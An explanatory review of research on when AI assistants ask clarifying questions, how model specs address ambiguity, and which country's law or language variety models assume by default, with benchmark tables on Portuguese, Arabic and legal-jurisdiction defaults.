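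All these conversations had simulated users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulation with nine people. The people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that it rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than REVOIR predicts. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap when 19 people worked with an AI planner. When the planner produced a bad plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. An assistant that relies on corrections could overestimate how much it will learn from them.

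### Who loses when the average is best

In the ordinary translation example, picking Brazilian Portuguese gives the best average, but users who want Brazilian always get 10, while the minority who want European always get 4. Asking would give everyone 8.5, which would lower the average by only 0.3 and more than double the minority's result.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. Users fall into two groups with opposite preferences, though individuals sometimes differ from their group. An assistant asks about some preferences and infers the rest, and each question subtracts as much value as a correct guess adds. If one group is much larger than the other, the best policy on average can be to ask nothing and treat everyone as a member of the majority. For example, when 90% of users belong to one group and there are only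 three preferences to learn, asking is never worthwhile, even if preferences within each group are almost uniform. A single answer could let the assistant serve people in the smaller group well, but there are too few of them to justify asking everyone.

The conclusion changes if unequal results count against a policy. Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics in which γ sets how much inequality matters. At γ = 0 only the average counts, and higher values give more weight to the worst results. In the translation example, a mild setting of γ = 1, which amounts to comparing geometric means, is enough to favor asking. The score is 8.5 for asking and 8.3 for picking Brazilian Portuguese.

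They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to identify each person's two favorites by asking about some kinds and guessing the rest, with a penalty of 0.3 of a correct guess per question. Four questions gave the best average. The best number was nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. But more concern for equality doesn't always mean more questions. In the mathematical model, where the penalty per question is larger, asking about everything leaves every user equally badly off, and the best number of questions falls again beyond some value of γ.

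This argument applies most strongly when the same people keep getting the wrong result. An assistant that always makes the best guess will give a user from Lisbon Brazilian text every time they don't specify which variety of Portuguese they want. If it asks once and remembers the answer, that one question helps with all their later requests. Park and colleagues leave such memory to future work.

### Where the estimates go wrong

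A model's probability estimates may be biased toward its defaults. A model trained mostly on Brazilian text could both write Brazilian Portuguese by default and overestimate how many users want it. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.97 that the user with the print job wants Brazilian Portuguese, when the true figure is 0.8. It calculates an expected regret of 0.03 × 30 = 0.9. Asking would take 1.5 points off the score, so it writes in Brazilian Portuguese without asking. Its estimated average score is 9.1, but the true average is 4, and asking would have scored 8.5.

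Simulating users with the same model is unlikely to reveal this mistake, because the simulated users would mostly want Brazilian Portuguese too. Outside evidence, such as where a product's users live, would be a better check. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a mistake would matter more.

A small sample can also miss a reading. Even if each simulated user had the right one-in-five chance of wanting European Portuguese, all ten would want Brazilian about 11% of the time. Ten simulated users would miss a reading that one user in twenty intends about 60% of the time. A reading that rare can still be worth asking about if a mistake would be serious.

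When probabilities are unreliable, an assistant can decide without them. Tang and colleagues measure the importance of a missing fact by minimax regret, which is the worst-case loss from the safest available plan. For the ordinary translation, the worst-case loss is 6 for picking, 1.5 for asking and 2 for giving both, so this rule favours asking. It protects people with uncommon needs, but an assistant following it would also ask whether "Boston" means the one in Georgia. The rule makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and nobody has good evidence about how common each reading is.

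The list of readings may also be incomplete. Saparina and Lapata note that if a simulated user misses plausible options, the assistant does worse later. The assistant can't give weight to a reading that isn't on the list, and a closed question may not reveal it. A user in Angola who is asked "Brazilian or European?" might choose whichever seems closer, whereas "Which country are your readers in?" would reveal the difference. REVOIR can add new guesses after each reply, which helps if the reply hints at a reading that wasn't on the list.

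Judging questions one at a time causes a different problem, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The answer to the question about an employer's notice period, for example, can depend on both the country and the length of service. If neither fact changes the best answer without the other, the calculation can rate each question as not worth asking, even though asking both would be well worth it. Tang and colleagues found such a case in a task about planning shared rides, where a 25-minute limit on each ride changed the best plan only once the other missing facts were known.

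Current models are also poor at choosing which facts to ask about. Tang and colleagues gave four leading models 43 planning tasks with facts missing, and used a solver to identify which missing facts affected the best plan. In one task about rides, the best plan depended on vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline but not on vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline. Overall, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not. A model can therefore ask many questions without learning much that improves its answer.

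The burden a question places on the user is the hardest number to estimate, and most of these studies assume one. Dong and colleagues give every question the same burden, although a fifth question is probably more annoying than the first. Park and colleagues assume that questions burden all users equally, and say that this isn't true in practice. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier research for overlooking the long, frustrating conversations that clarification can cause. Some questions also intrude on privacy, as when an assistant asks which medicines someone takes.

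In the ordinary translation example, a question is worth at most 1.2. A professional translator who can answer in a word might put its cost at 0.5 and be glad to be asked, while someone dictating from a car might put it at 5. REVOIR lets users set how many words they are willing to read and write, and Berant and colleagues train an assistant to follow stated costs for questions and words. Few people would know what numbers to enter, but an assistant can learn something from their behavior. Someone who replies to a question with "just pick one" probably won't welcome another.

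## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

AI developers have begun to publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, point out that developers have little independent guidance on how to write them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, its Model Spec defines how the company wants its models to follow instructions, resolve conflicts between those instructions and respect users' freedom.

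### OpenAI's rule on unclear requests

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default in the first version, from May 2024. The February 2025 version added stating assumptions, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule that the model should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In its announcement of that version, OpenAI wrote that models should work to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details" and said this was among the requests it had heard.

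OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the guidance on ambiguity in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should cover the possible interpretations if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection.

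"Covering the bases" seems to mean answering several readings at once, so the preferred response seems to have moved from asking, to stating an assumption, to giving several answers. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice, and each wording is loose enough to permit any of these responses. Words like "necessary" and "appropriate" also leave the model to make the difficult judgment of whether a question is worth asking. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

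The October 2025 version comes closer to a usable test. OpenAI (2025) treats misunderstanding a task as a safety risk, and gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To avoid this, the model should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. A model applying that test would have no reason to ask which blood thinner the patient in the surgeon example takes.

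Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, and thinks the October 2026 changes may have widened the difference.

### Who can override the rule

The February 2025 rule was a guideline, the weakest of the Model Spec's levels of authority. From strongest to weakest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody can override a root rule. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but users can override a guideline implicitly. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who writes "one-word answer please" has probably overridden the guideline on clarifying questions. Rules against causing physical harm are at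 the root level, so a question about medicines might still need a longer answer.

Developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, can override it too. A pharmacy could tell its assistant to ask for the name of the drug every time, and the maker of a voice assistant could ban follow-up questions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test prompt in which a developer has limited the model to a single haiku per response and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes only if it writes one. A model under that instruction also couldn't ask a normal clarifying question.

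Some developers feed the model's output straight into another program, which expects a fixed format. OpenAI notes that a model used this way can't detect whether there is an end user. The 2024 defaults already mentioned the "different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use". Suppose a retailer's software sends 5,000 product descriptions to be translated into Portuguese, one at a time. If the model replies "Brazilian or European?", the shop may print that question on a product page. The developer has to specify the variety of Portuguese in advance, or the model has to guess.

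### What the assistant already knows about the user

A model can often find the missing detail without asking. Under the October 2025 rules, if it can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies, while considering cues such as the time between messages. If a user mentioned warfarin ten messages ago and now asks about drinking wine with "my blood thinner", the model should therefore answer about warfarin.

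This can fail in a long conversation, because ChatGPT cuts parts of conversations that are too long for the model to process. It prioritizes recent and relevant messages, but OpenAI warns that users may not know which parts the model still has access to. A user whose mention of warfarin was cut will believe they have already named the drug, so they have little reason to check which drug the answer is based on.

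The current version gives more attention to this kind of evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user, but shouldn't overgeneralise, override the details of the request or reveal private information. Where possible, it should use what it knows silently or mention it naturally.

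Silently using remembered information about a user has a drawback when the model relies on it to choose one member of a category. A model that remembers that a user lives in Lisbon might translate their letter into European Portuguese without comment, although the letter is for a client in São Paulo. Putting "In European Portuguese:" above the translation would read naturally, reveal nothing private and give the user a chance to object.

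### When the assistant acts for the user

OpenAI has separate principles for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. It added two in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should act within a scope agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly, that covers which actions it may take, what subgoals it may pursue and what costs it may incur. It should also prefer reversible steps, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones.

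These principles affect when an agent should ask. A user in a chat reads the reply straight away and can correct it, like the architects in the Minecraft study. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, so the natural time for a question is at the start, while it and the user are agreeing on the scope. After that, guessing is safer if the agent's steps are reversible. An agent told to translate a newsletter for "our Portuguese customers" and send it out could pick a variety of Portuguese and leave the email as a draft with a note about the choice, so that the user can correct it before it is sent.

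In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

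### Ten models and a thousand questions

The most detailed evidence on what models do with unclear questions comes from Su and Cardie, who gave ten models two tests using the 1,000 AmbigQA questions described earlier. In the first test, the model had to answer each question. In the second, it had to judge whether the question was ambiguous, explain why and list the interpretations. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, checked the responses from the first test for answers, refusals and clarifying questions. A response that both answered and asked a clarifying question was counted in both categories.

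The table gives the results when the models had only the question to go on. "Ambiguous" and "clear" are the human annotators' labels.

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
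| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 classified about 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only two when told to answer them. None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Seven answered more than 95% of them, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. The models hardly ever refused. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", and suggest that training rewards direct answers.

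The second column of figures suggests that the models recognise ambiguity less well than "knowing" implies. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, by 24 percentage points. When asked to look for ambiguity, most of the models are strongly biased towards calling questions ambiguous, while GPT-4 is just as strongly biased towards calling them clear.

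Developers therefore can't fix the problem by making models act on these judgments. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 725 of the 1,000 questions, including 263 that the annotators considered clear. It also judged about 65% of the narrower rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written each of those to have a single answer, so users who had already specified everything would still often be asked to clarify.

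The models rarely asked for clarification, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, asking about roughly 13 of the 575 ambiguous questions and one of the 425 clear ones.

### Problems with the count

Lee and colleagues found that many of the AmbigQA questions marked ambiguous have readings that don't conflict, so some of the direct answers were probably the right response. Su and Cardie also report that the models were asked to answer each question directly, which may have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions.

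The judge was not fully consistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. At least 99.2% should therefore have counted as plain answers, but the judge put only 91.7% in that class. That error is larger than any rate of asking in the table, so the differences between models are unreliable. The main result still holds, because even if every response outside the plain-answer class had been a request for clarification, no model would have asked about more than a fifth of the ambiguous questions.

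A more serious limitation is that the judge had no category for responses that state an assumption or cover every interpretation. If asked "Who played Annie?", a model could name the actress from each of the three films, say "In the 2014 film, it was...", or give only a name. The judge would record all three as plain answers, though only the last hides the ambiguity from the user. The study therefore shows that the models seldom asked for clarification, but not how often they hid the ambiguity.

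Su and Cardie also report a run with a setting named "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4o answered 53.6% of the ambiguous questions correctly in this run, compared with 53.4% in the main one. It had classified 80% of them as ambiguous, so its score would have dropped sharply if it had declined to answer all of those. The paper doesn't give the wording of the instruction, but the instruction seems to have had little effect on GPT-4o. The scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 on these questions fell by less than two points.

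### What happens when the model has documents

Assistants often search the web or a company's files before answering. To imitate this, Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised the average share of correct answers from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models that sometimes asked for clarification did so less often when given the passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked on 2.4% of ambiguous questions, down from 4.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.3%, down from 2.3%.

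Su and Cardie think the passages act mainly as a sign that the question can be answered, so the model stops considering whether the question has several meanings. But in their results, most models became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones when given passages, while asking even less. GPT-4o judged 62% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, down from 80% without passages, but the share of clear questions it judged ambiguous fell further, from 62% to 36%. The difference between the two rates grew for nine of the ten models, all but GPT-3.5 Turbo.

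Some of the drop in asking was an improvement. With passages, the rate at which Haiku asked for clarification on clear questions fell from 5.4% to 0.5%, so most of the questions that disappeared had been unnecessary. For category requests, though, documents can lead the model to answer about the wrong member of the category. If a search for "alcohol and blood thinners" returns three pages about warfarin, the model can give a confident, well-sourced answer about warfarin with no sign that this user takes a different blood thinner.

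### The kinds of ambiguity that models notice

When models correctly judged a question to be ambiguous and explained why, they gave different reasons from people. GPT-5 sorted the explanations into Su and Cardie's types. Models were more likely than people to say that several people or things share a name, and much less likely to mention scope, meaning that the question doesn't specify a level or subset. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

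The difference matters for categories because terms like "blood thinner" and "statin" leave open which subset the user means. But Su and Cardie's examples of scope mostly concern how detailed the answer should be, as with the question about the Colosseum, and ignoring that kind of ambiguity does no harm. The comparison also covers only ambiguity that the models had already detected, so it can't show how many scope problems they missed.

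### Would asking have helped?

Even if the user had clarified the question, these models often wouldn't have known the answer. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 55% of the narrower rewrites, which contain the detail that a user's reply would supply. It got every rewrite right for only 21% of the ambiguous questions, so an assistant that tried to cover all the readings would have made at least one mistake in about four out of five responses.

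Giving the model passages didn't change this much. With them, GPT-4.1 answered 59% of the rewrites correctly, and it answered every rewrite correctly for 25% of the ambiguous questions. These are trivia questions with an average of more than four readings each, so a model might do better on a question about four well-known statins. Still, some of the apparent reluctance to ask was a lack of knowledge, which asking the user couldn't have fixed.

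### Newer models

The ten models were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT that February, and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates to November 2026. It is also unclear which Claude models were among the ten, because the paper's text refers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, but one of its tables lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

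Most of the models in the study also predate the practice of training models to reason at length before answering. More reasoning might help a model detect that a question is open, but its answer may still not mention this. Su and Cardie cite AbstentionBench (2025), subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, which tests whether models hold back when they shouldn't answer and includes underspecified questions.

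Newer models sometimes handle ambiguity without asking, as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did when it listed several Santas in one reply. Su and Cardie's method would have counted that reply as a plain answer, so a current model that rarely asks could be either ignoring other readings or covering them in its answer.

Models that researchers set up to ask questions can ask too many, as happened in the trivia and planning tests by Nguyen-Hien, Tang and their colleagues. Current models may therefore need as much help choosing which questions to ask as they do with asking them.

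### How the rules compare with the behaviour

OpenAI told its models to ask clarifying questions when appropriate and to state their assumptions. All six of its models in Su and Cardie's study asked about fewer than one ambiguous question in a hundred, but this doesn't show that they broke the rule. A wrong guess about who played Annie is harmless, and the user can easily ask again, so it could be reasonable not to ask for clarification. Stating assumptions takes only a few words, so that part of the rule applies even to trivia. A fair test of compliance would count how often the models stated their assumptions, which the study did not do.

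OpenAI's own tests don't settle how its models handle underspecified requests. Guo and Wolfe used 596 prompts to check 225 clauses of the Model Spec, fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking may have scored highest partly because it favoured its own style when grading. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for clarifying questions, and they warn that their scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. The published prompts also leave out agents, for which a wrong guess can be hardest to undo.

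Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed its products in ways that make some responses to ambiguity harder. In May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses", a description that would fit many labelled lists of readings. On 29 October, the day it published the new Model Spec, it made GPT-6 more concise for people on the free plan and its cheaper Go plan. A concise answer can cover two readings of a question, but eight would be hard to fit.

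Other changes reduce the need for questions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it promised "less back and forth" and said the model could set out a plan before starting so that the user could redirect it partway through. A user in Lisbon could then correct a plan to translate into Brazilian Portuguese before the model has finished, but only if the plan includes the choice of variety and they read it.

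## Which country's law and which variety of a language do models assume?

Su and Cardie's experiments show how rarely models ask about an unclear question, but not which reading they choose when they answer without asking. Other researchers have measured that choice in two common cases: questions about law and public services, which often don't name the country, and requests for text in a language, which often don't name the variety.

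### Sixty prompts without a country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whether models infer which country's law applies from the language of a question. They wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, employment, healthcare and other public matters, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed any mention of countries, statutes or agencies. Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version. They tested seven models, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

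Every model answered every prompt under three conditions, producing 2,520 responses. The first condition had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). The second had a system prompt that told the model to be helpful and to answer directly and concisely, and the third had one that required a single best answer. An annotator fluent in both languages labelled each response by the country whose rules it described, without seeing which model had written it. Responses that compared several countries or kept to general principles had their own labels.

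The table pools the seven models.

| System prompt | Language of prompt | US law | Chinese law | Another country's law | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
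| One answer only | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US law and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. Without that instruction, over 70% of the English responses compared countries or stayed general, and only 24% assumed US law. About half of the Chinese responses already assumed Chinese law without the instruction, so adding it hardly changed that share.

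A developer who tells a model to give one definite answer may therefore get US law without asking for it. Asking only for concise answers left the share of responses that assumed US law almost unchanged, but many English responses then stated general principles instead of comparing countries.

The language of the prompt affected which country's law the models assumed more than the developer's country did. Under the one-answer instruction, the Chinese-made models assumed US law for 81% of English prompts and the American-made models for 70%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never assumed US law when the prompt was in Chinese. The models also differed in how readily they committed to one country's law. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used US law in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

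The prompts are noun phrases, and real users usually write more. Someone asking about overtime might mention a wage in euros or the name of their union. Wang and Suresh therefore describe the prompts as a probe of the models' defaults, not a sample of what people ask. Some of the prompts also contain clues to a country despite the effort to remove them, and it was reasonable for a model's answer to reflect those clues. The English versions use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one of them uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of an appeal procedure in mainland law.

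One person did most of the labelling, though a second coder checked 150 responses and agreed on 125 of them. The labels record which country an answer describes, but not whether the answer states that it is assuming that country. A response that opens with "In the United States" and one that only tells the user to contact the IRS, the US tax agency, are both labelled as US law. The study also has no label for clarifying questions.

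The study also didn't measure harm, since no users took part. But Wang and Suresh cite a business magazine's report that Canadian accountants spent the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated advice based on US rules.

### American answers to real questions

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,077 real questions that people had asked chatbots and evaluates three models on them. One of its criteria comes close to measuring silent choice. If a question gives no sign of a country, an answer fails when it presents American agencies, laws or sums of money as if they applied everywhere, such as by saying that bank deposits are insured up to $250,000, and passes when it makes clear that its information is American.

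The table gives the percentage of answers that failed. "Analytical" questions call for comparison, advice or judgment.

| Model | Factual, no web search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |

Web search raised the average failure rate from 9.1% to 13.1%. It lowered Gemini's rate but roughly doubled Claude's and raised GPT-5.4's. One possible reason for the increases is that a search in English returns many American pages, which the model summarises without specifying where they apply.

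These rates are lower than Wang and Suresh's 74.5%, but the two studies count different things. Many of the real questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so a model can hardly fail them. The failure rate must be higher among questions whose answers depend on the country.

The scores are also rough. Two annotators often disagreed about this criterion. Their kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.28 before they discussed their differences and 0.40 afterwards. A language model matched the human labels on 83% of 31 test answers and then did the full scoring. All the questions were in English, so the results don't cover other languages.

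### "Chinese" and "Arabic" as macrolanguages

ISO 639-3, the international standard that gives each language a three-letter code, classifies Chinese (zho) as a macrolanguage, a group of closely related languages that people treat as a single language for some purposes. Chinese includes Mandarin (cmn) and Cantonese (yue). Arabic (ara) is also a macrolanguage. It includes Standard Arabic (arb), the language of formal writing and news broadcasts, and many spoken languages, such as Egyptian Arabic (arz) and the Sa'idi Arabic of southern Egypt (aec).

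The standard gives an assistant a ready-made list of members, which it lacks for most categories. But the list doesn't show when the difference between members matters. Cantonese speakers generally write formal documents in a standard written Chinese based on Mandarin. A user who needs a business letter for Hong Kong therefore has to specify traditional characters, because the language codes don't cover scripts. If the user needs a film script with natural dialogue for Hong Kong, they may well want Cantonese.

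An assistant that checked only for macrolanguages would miss that "Portuguese" is underspecified. Portuguese is not a macrolanguage, so it has only one code (por), and software marks the Brazilian and European varieties with regional tags, pt-BR and pt-PT.

### Brazilian and European Portuguese

*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) measured which variety of Portuguese models write by default and whether they can switch. Two language experts wrote 74 conversations, with 203 user messages, about everyday subjects such as transport and shopping. The messages avoid words that belong to one variety but invite replies that reveal which variety the model is using. For example, a question about getting around while the car is being repaired will probably lead to a mention of buses.

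Twenty models answered these messages with no variety requested, with a request for Brazilian Portuguese, and with a request for European Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

| Model | No variety requested | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 4 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 | 7 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 45 | 12 | 93 |
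| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 7 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 8 | 33 |
| Sabiá-4 (specialised in Brazilian) | 8 | 5 | 87 |
| AMALIA 9B (specialised in European) | 91 | 35 | 96 |

By default, 18 of the 20 models scored below 50. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and AMALIA, a model trained for European Portuguese. Ferreira and colleagues describe the newer models near the middle of the scale as more balanced, but that isn't necessarily good for users. An average of 49 could come from writing about half the replies in each variety or from mixing the two within each reply. In both cases, a user in Lisbon can't rely on getting European Portuguese.

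Gemini scored its own replies as well as the other models'. However, a separate classifier also gave Gemini a score of 99 when European Portuguese was requested, and across 200 sample replies, Gemini's scores were closer to the two human experts' scores than the experts' scores were to each other.

A user who writes in European Portuguese has arguably already specified the variety, but models don't always follow it. Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026) say in *ALBA* that it is difficult to get a reply free of Brazilian influence even when the input is in European Portuguese.

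### Standard, Cairene and southern Egyptian Arabic

The variety a model prefers can also depend on social standing within a country. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares the Arabic of educated people in Cairo with Sa'idi Arabic, Egypt's second most spoken dialect, which many Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated.

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to two versions of a sentence. Eida and colleagues took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi Arabic and made a Cairene version of each, usually by changing a single feature such as the future tense marker. They made a third version with an invented form in the same place. Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about half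 the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the models ranked the Sa'idi version above the invented one in around 90% of cases, so they did distinguish real Sa'idi forms from invented ones.

The models' preference was strong enough to override the context, since the rest of each sentence was usually still in Sa'idi. In a separate comparison, every model except one with extra training on Egyptian Arabic preferred Standard Arabic to the speech of three Egyptian cities. Among those cities, Aswan, in the far south, ranked ahead of Alexandria and Cairo, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the capital.

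A second experiment tested whether the dialect of an exam question affects how well models answer it. The differences were mostly small. Jais 2, for example, answered 65.4% of one set of questions correctly when they contained a Cairene feature and 64.3% when they contained a Sa'idi one. The gap widened to about three points with two or more features changed.

When a model called NileChat answered the Cairene version of a question correctly, it got the Sa'idi version wrong 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 28% to 32% in the other direction. Most of the loss on Sa'idi therefore comes from the model's answers changing easily, and only a little from bias against the dialect. Statistical tests found a fairly consistent disadvantage for Sa'idi only in Jais 2. All the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle dialects better.

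### Does it help to name the variety or the country?

The earlier calculation about Portuguese assumed that an assistant can write whichever variety the user chooses. That is nearly true of the best models in the Portuguese test but false of Qwen3 8B. Its score is 33 when the user chooses European Portuguese, so a user who takes the time to answer "Brazilian or European?" with "European" still gets mostly Brazilian text.

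A model can follow a request for a particular variety at first and then drift away from it. The researchers named the variety only in the first message, and models that started with weak European Portuguese tended to drift towards Brazilian over the next two replies. Models that started well generally stayed consistent. A developer could try repeating the chosen variety in every message, although the study didn't test this.

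The same problem is milder in English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models mostly write American English unless told otherwise, and that asking for British English shifts the output but doesn't reliably remove American forms. On one set of questions, about 30% of Llama 3.3's replies still counted as American after such a request.

Eida and colleagues didn't ask models to write Sa'idi, so their results don't show how well models would do if a user requested it by name. But a model that assigns a higher probability to Cairene forms in the middle of a Sa'idi sentence will probably use them when it tries to write Sa'idi. An assistant that offers a list of dialects implies that it can write them all, so it should leave out or flag the ones it writes badly.

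Naming the country doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the right law either. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models legal scenarios and asked for the outcome of each in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Chinese law may require a guardian to ratify the contract, California law may let the minor cancel it, and German law may require a legal representative's consent or later approval. Models could often select the correct set of three outcomes from a list, but failed to match each outcome to its jurisdiction. They also struggled to cite the right laws. A reply that covers several jurisdictions could therefore include all the right rules but attribute them to the wrong places.

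### Where the defaults come from

Models learn to write mainly by predicting text, so they tend to reproduce whatever is most common in their training data. There is far more Brazilian than European Portuguese text online. *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mandarin Wikipedia has about 1.5 million pages and the Cantonese one about 146,000. The imbalance affects facts as well as wording. Pei and colleagues wrote 294 questions in Mandarin about facts found in the introduction of a Cantonese article but not in the introduction of its Mandarin counterpart. Six models consistently failed to answer these questions unaided, but did much better when given the Cantonese introduction.

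The Portuguese results suggest that the early, large-scale stage of training matters most. Gervásio 8B, a version of Meta's Llama that its developers adapted to European Portuguese at a later stage, scored 12.7 by default, almost the same as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B (12.6). AMALIA, which was trained on European Portuguese in both stages, scored 91. Still, changes in training can make a large difference. Qwen3 8B scored 33 when asked for European Portuguese, while its slightly larger successor, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 86.

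For law, Wang and Suresh suggest that models learn to associate a language with a place. English phrases such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies, and Chinese legal terms near those of mainland institutions. This would explain why Chinese-made models also answer English questions with US law. Another possible cause is human feedback. If mainly American annotators rate a model's answers during training, they may not notice that an answer assumes their own country. The study can't separate these causes from each other or from hidden instructions that a company adds to its product.

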